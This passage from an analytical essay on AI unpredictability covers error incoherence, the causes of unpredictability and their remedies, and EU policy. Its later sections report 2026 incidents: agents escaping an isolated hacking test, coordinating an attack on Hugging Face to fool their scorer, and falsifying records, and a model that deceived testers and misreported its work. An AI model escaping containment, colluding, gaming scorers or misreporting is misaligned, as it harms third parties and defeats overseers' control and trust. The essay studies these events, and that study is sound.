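These limits arise because the observer has only records, not because the AI is cleverer than she is. Assuming that it is competent helps her, because she can rule out any decision a competent agent wouldn't make. If she could run a frozen copy of the medical AI on invented patients who take the extra drug, she could see which treatment it picks. Bellot and colleagues draw the related conclusion that people should try to design or infer AI systems' world models.

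### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system's failures serve no goal at all, knowing its goal won't help anyone foresee them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is of this kind. They split it with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose two robots are each meant to stop 50 cm from a wall. One always stops at 60 cm. The other stops at 40 cm half the time and at 60 cm the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100 cm². The first robot's error is all bias, because it is wrong in the same way every time. The second robot is right on average, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

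For tasks that a system either passes or fails, this share has a simple meaning. If the system passes task $i$ in a fraction $p_i$ of its runs, its average squared error on that task is $1 - p_i$, and the variance is $p_i(1 - p_i)$. So

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

which is the probability that a system that has just failed will pass if it tries the same task again.

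The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would resist being shut down. The researchers recorded which automatic tests each software repair passed. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version of the formula that compares probabilities. Other versions gave similar patterns.

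The clearest result is that, on every task, models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. They split the runs at the median length, and errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent, although accuracy was about the same. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some wrong answers may take more steps to justify, in which case the longer runs would contain a wider variety of errors.

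The results on model size are mixed, and Hägele and colleagues summarize the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently. On the hardest ones, inconsistency stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so inconsistent errors made up a larger share of the remaining error.

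"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Its hypothetical example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Replies to the study

RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He accepts the finding about length. On size, consistency stayed the same or improved with larger models in most experiments, and he thinks the abstract emphasised the few exceptions. He also thinks the smaller networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, so their errors are not evidence about wrong goals.

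He mainly objects to the word "incoherent". The measure is a share of error, so a system that rarely errs can still score close to 1, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. A powerful system with a high score could still pursue harmful goals very effectively. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior author, replied that a system with very little bias would put people in a much better position. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

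RobertM's remaining worry is a system that hides its aims during testing. Its measured errors might all be harmless and inconsistent, and people could not use them to predict what it would do later. This seems the most serious objection, because the study can measure bias only against a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

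One other reader pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random, so a perfect rock-paper-scissors player could count as incoherent. Another thought the finding about length was trivial, since harder tasks produce more mistakes. That explanation seems insufficient for pass-or-fail tasks. If a system had the same chance of passing every task in a set, and making the tasks harder only lowered that chance, a second attempt would be less likely to succeed and the measure would fall.

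One reader defended the study by arguing that if training produces very capable systems with the wrong goals, their failures should be consistent, like those of a program that learned to run to the right in a platform game instead of fetching the coin. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that training doesn't produce such systems, though the reader suggested calling it "extremely weak evidence". Someone from the study's side replied, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

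The measurements are more useful for forecasting existing systems, although the models tested date from 2025 and much stronger ones have appeared since. People can predict a consistent error once they have seen it, like the sorting machine's trouble with red ink, but even a forecaster who knows a system's exact success rate on a task is limited in how well they can predict inconsistent errors. If longer tasks bring more inconsistent errors, an agent that works for a day may be hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with its being more capable than the forecaster.

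Operators can reduce this kind of error by averaging. When Hägele and colleagues combined several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. This works for questions, but not for actions an agent can take only once, such as sending a customer an email.

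## One phenomenon or several

Combining several answers from a system reduces the errors that vary from run to run. It doesn't help with a sorting machine that misreads red ink every time, or with one that a fraudster has learned to fool. If different kinds of surprise need different fixes, "unpredictability" may refer to several problems.

### Scurvy and late trains

Sailors with scurvy had bleeding gums, reopened wounds and deep tiredness. These looked like separate complaints, but a lack of vitamin C caused them all, and lemons cured them. Late trains have much less in common. Snow may delay one train, and a driver's flu may delay another. A clerk can measure both delays in minutes, but clearing the snow would prevent only the first.

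Unpredictability could count as one phenomenon if a single definition covers every case, every case has the same cause, or one remedy works for all of them. Scurvy meets all three criteria, since vitamin C deficiency causes every case and vitamin C treats it. Lateness has a single definition but many causes, so meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

Freiesleben and Grote similarly ask whether "robustness" is a "vague umbrella term" for things with no shared structure, and whether a more precise concept such as generalisation could replace it. They reject both ideas, but accept that people want robustness for different reasons. The maker of a self-driving car has to worry about attackers, while an epidemiologist who estimates the spread of a virus may worry more about people changing their behaviour in response to the estimate. Their main argument against the umbrella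 view is that one definition, with blanks for what stays stable and what changes, fits all the known kinds of robustness. That is a good argument for a shared definition, but things that share a definition, such as late trains, can still have different causes.

### The case for one phenomenon

In every case, from the die to the superintelligence, someone tries and fails to predict something about a system. Once we specify who is predicting what, and with which information, we can measure unpredictability the same way in all of them, by the error of the best available predictor.

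Using a single measure of unpredictability has practical advantages. Suppose a company's forecasts of which parcels its robots will deliver have a Brier score of 0.20. A weather report would lower the score to 0.12, and a month of extra tests to 0.18. If the two cost the same, the company should buy the weather report, even though they address different kinds of ignorance. The company can also measure how unpredictable its robots are before anyone knows why they fail.

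Naming the predictor's lack of knowledge as the shared cause of all unpredictability explains little, because it comes close to restating that the predictor can't predict the outcome. It also doesn't fit true chance, where there may be nothing further to know.

### The case for several

The supposed causes of unpredictability can occur separately. A die involves chance but no learning, the logistic map is chaotic without any chance, and a fraudster can fool a machine whose parameters are all public. The causes are also different kinds of thing. Chance is a property of a process, while opacity depends on what a person knows. Superior capability is a comparison between a system and its predictor, and an attack depends on who chooses the input.

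A remedy for opacity, unpredictability or lack of robustness can make one of the others worse, which seems to me the best argument for treating them as separate phenomena. A company that publishes its model's parameters makes the model less opaque to users, but gives attackers a copy to test attacks on. If it picks between several networks at random, the system is harder to attack, but users are less able to predict what answer they will get.

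A single measure also can't always show how much each cause contributes to unpredictability. Suppose a robot has one brake setting for heavy parcels and one for light parcels, and fails whenever the setting doesn't suit the load. Half the parcels are heavy, and each setting is in use half the time, independently of the load. The manufacturer keeps the setting secret and nobody records the weights, so a forecaster can only predict a 50% chance of failure, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Her score stays at 0.25 if she learns only the weights or only the setting, and falls to 0 if she learns both. The 0.25 can't be divided between secrecy and missing data, because neither remedy helps without the other. A company that tried the remedies one at a time would wrongly conclude that both were useless.

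### Causes and remedies

Suppose an operator wants to predict whether a system's next action will be acceptable. She might collect more data on what the system has done, or get more access, for example to its parameters, training data or random seeds. She could also buy more computing power, or narrow the field of use by limiting the system's tasks, users or possible actions. The table shows the likely effect of each on her forecast.

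| Source | More data | More access | More computation | Narrower use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Gives better odds, but doesn't reveal the next draw | Yes, if the software's seed is available; no for true chance | Not by itself | Yes, if every likely draw is acceptable |
| Chaos | Helps mainly with long-run averages | Yes, if it reveals the starting point precisely | Only with a precise starting point | Yes, if she needs to forecast fewer steps |
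| Learning | Yes, if the records come from the conditions of use | Partly, by exposing gaps in the training data | Yes, if she can train and test a copy first | Yes, within conditions that the data cover |
| Opacity | Yes, while conditions stay familiar | Yes against secrecy; much less against sheer size | Yes, if she has a copy to run | Yes, because past results then cover more of what happens |
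| Brittleness | Yes, if the records include cases near the edge | Sometimes, by exposing a shortcut | Yes, by testing more variations | Yes, once she knows where the system fails |
| Attack | Little, because attackers choose unusual cases | Helps her find flaws, but can help attackers too | Partly, since she can't search every input | Yes, if it limits who can supply inputs |
| Superior capability | Helps more with results than with methods | Yes, if it includes a copy to run | Yes, with a copy and the same input | Yes, if few actions remain possible |

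Narrower use is the only remedy that can help in every row. This doesn't show that unpredictability is one phenomenon, because the remedy has little to do with the causes. A railway could reduce every kind of lateness by adding ten minutes to each journey in the timetable, even though snow and flu are different problems. The longer timetable would also take up passengers' time, and narrowing the use of an AI system likewise makes it less useful. A pharmacy chatbot that can only give opening hours is very predictable, but it can't help a father with a sick child.

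Running a copy of the system beforehand is the next most general remedy. It combines access with computation, and it can help with everything in the table except true chance, as long as the operator has the exact input. That input may not exist yet if it comes from an attacker or another company's agent.

### How official lists treat it

In its white paper on AI (2020), the European Commission listed opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour as characteristics of many AI technologies. It warned that these may make it hard to check whether AI complies with laws that protect fundamental rights, and to enforce those laws.

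Unpredictability is partly a result of other items on the list, since complexity can make a system opaque, and both complexity and opacity can make it harder to predict. Partial autonomy mainly affects how much a wrong prediction matters, because nobody checks each action before the system takes it. A thermostat, for example, runs all day without supervision and is easy to predict.

The mixture is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, since each item can hinder enforcement. But the explanation after the list is mostly about opacity. The Commission points out that authorities and affected people may be unable to verify how a system reached a decision, which is more a problem of explaining past decisions than of predicting new ones.

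Elsewhere the white paper discusses unpredictability without using the word. It describes harmful outcomes that nobody could have anticipated when designing a system, because they come from patterns the system finds while learning in use. It also says that software updates and machine learning can create risks that a product didn't have when it went on sale, whereas existing safety law focuses on risks present at the time of sale. Both passages are about change after sale, so they don't cover the unexpected behaviour that a system can produce even if it never changes.

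Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who work at the Commission's research centre, drew up a different list for their study of injury claims: lack of causality, opacity, unpredictability and continual learning. Lack of causality here means that a system has learned which things occur together but not what causes what. They link this to unpredictability because such a system may respond badly to new situations, so their list also puts unpredictability beside some of its causes. They left out complexity and autonomy because ordinary machines can have both, and because designers choose how much autonomy to give a system. The last point matters for the table, because an operator who reduces a system's autonomy narrows its use.

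The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes neither opacity nor unpredictability in its definition of an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to generate outputs. Adaptation is optional, so a model that stays fixed after deployment can qualify, and so can a system whose inferences anyone could follow. *Inside the Black Box* (2025), a commentary from Britain's Institute for the Future of Work, quotes the definition and takes it to mean that people should not expect AI to be always predictable, but the definition is broader than that reading suggests.

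The Act's duties do involve prediction. As IFOW explains, providers have to consider foreseeable misuse, and the Act defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The white paper treats unpredictability as a characteristic of the technology, while these duties require a particular company to foresee what might happen. The Act's approach fits the evidence better, because whether anyone can foresee a system's behaviour depends on who is trying and what they know. The difference may not reflect a change of mind, though, since a legal definition and a description of a problem serve different purposes.

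### July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment it meant to seal off from the internet, but the agents got out. The research organisation METR investigated with Redwood Research, at OpenAI's request. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

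The general kind of behaviour was unsurprising. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. Forlini describes reward hacking as a known issue in training.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) also describes more specific warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another, and a team at the company noticed this along with forbidden internet access. In late June, a security alarm led staff to a test in which agents were communicating again, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the company found and repaired a more serious breach, then resumed its hacking tests. The leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't grasped the significance of the messages. OpenAI concedes that,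 with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Warnings look clearer afterwards, and a fair judgement would also require knowing how many similar alarms came to nothing. Still, some employees had information that would have improved the leaders' forecasts, so part of the unpredictability came from how information moved within the company.

The details were much harder to foresee. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, knew from the start of her work that several models had been involved, but in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) she lists what she still got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately to steal the answers to their tests. In fact, the agents had already found a way to produce the answers, and most of those that attacked wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. She also hadn't expected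 agents to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had never set up this check, so the attack was partly based on a false belief. Someone who knew only that the agents wanted to pass the test could have predicted that they would try to cheat, but would have needed to know about this false belief to predict what they would attack and why. The agents' superior capability explains some of the surprise, since they found weaknesses that nobody had known about, but they were also less well informed than the people they surprised.

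Forecasting each agent separately wouldn't have revealed the danger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so fewer than 4% joined the attack. A forecaster who gave every agent a zero chance of attacking would have had a Brier score below 0.04 and still missed the attack. The table has no row for interaction between agents, though such interaction may have mattered more here than anything in the table.

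The difficulty of the tasks might have been a useful warning sign. OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on tasks that might be impossible, and Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among the hardest 22%. A forecaster could use this pattern to predict where trouble is likely, though it was found only after the fact and comes from one incident.

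More data and more access were less useful than usual in this case. METR had over a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, but it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained false entries made by the agents under investigation. The false entries METR saw were all small, but records of past behaviour are a less reliable guide to what a system will do when the system can edit them.

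### September 2026

The second case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of why OpenAI cancelled the release. In tests of how well the model followed people's intentions, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also carried out tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

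After these tests, OpenAI's staff could predict that some users would encounter the model's overreach, though presumably not which users or on which tasks. The result may well have surprised them, since they had been aiming for a release within weeks. The company still didn't know the cause when it made its decision, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026) reports that the company planned to investigate. So OpenAI could predict a behaviour that it couldn't yet explain. Nobody will find out how accurate the prediction was, because the company acted on it.

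The July agents were taking part in a test of how well they could hack, whereas the September tests measured whether the model was honest and stayed within its authority. A test result is direct evidence only about what the testers chose to measure, so the two cases don't show that testing failed in July and worked in September. The comparison is also limited because the models were different and the July agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

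| | July agents | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Would some overreach occur? | Foreseeable from earlier behaviour | Foreseeable after the tests |
| Which action, and when? | Not foreseen | Not foreseeable from the reported results |
| Did anyone know the cause beforehand? | Partly: reward hacking was familiar, but nobody foresaw the agents' cooperation on this scale | No: OpenAI still had to investigate |

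Detecting bad behaviour quickly can reduce the need to predict it. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access during training. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), a monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than a week, but nobody had predicted this incident any better, and two and a half hours could still be too long if an agent can do serious damage in minutes.

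### One relation with many causes

All cases of unpredictability involve the same relation between a predictor and some feature of a system. But like lateness, unpredictability has many causes, and the only remedy they share is giving the system less to do. This combination explains why the word is useful and why people who use it so often talk past each other.

A critic could reply that the relation is too general to guide anyone. A railway operator whose trains run late can't use a definition of lateness to decide whether to order snowploughs or hire drivers. Similarly, OpenAI knew in September that its model overstepped its authority more than the previous one, but it couldn't tell from this what to change. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that a model has to stay within its authority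 and also keep working when a task gets difficult, but training it to do more of one can mean it does less of the other. A general account of prediction wouldn't show developers how to balance the two.

The objection is right about remedies, but the relation can still help people find the cause. An operator can change one part of it at a time and see whether her forecasts improve. She might run the same task twenty times with the same wording. If the results differ, the cause is chance or rounding. If they agree, she can reword the task slightly, and different results would then show that the system is brittle. If a colleague who has seen the training data makes better forecasts, lack of access is part of her problem. In OpenAI's case, comparing what the staff knew in June with what the leaders knew would have pointed to a remedy unrelated to the models.

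This procedure changes one thing at a time, so it fails when two causes work together, as with the robot's brakes and its parcels. It also can't detect an attacker who hasn't appeared yet, and twenty runs of a single agent would have given little warning of what 700 agents did together.
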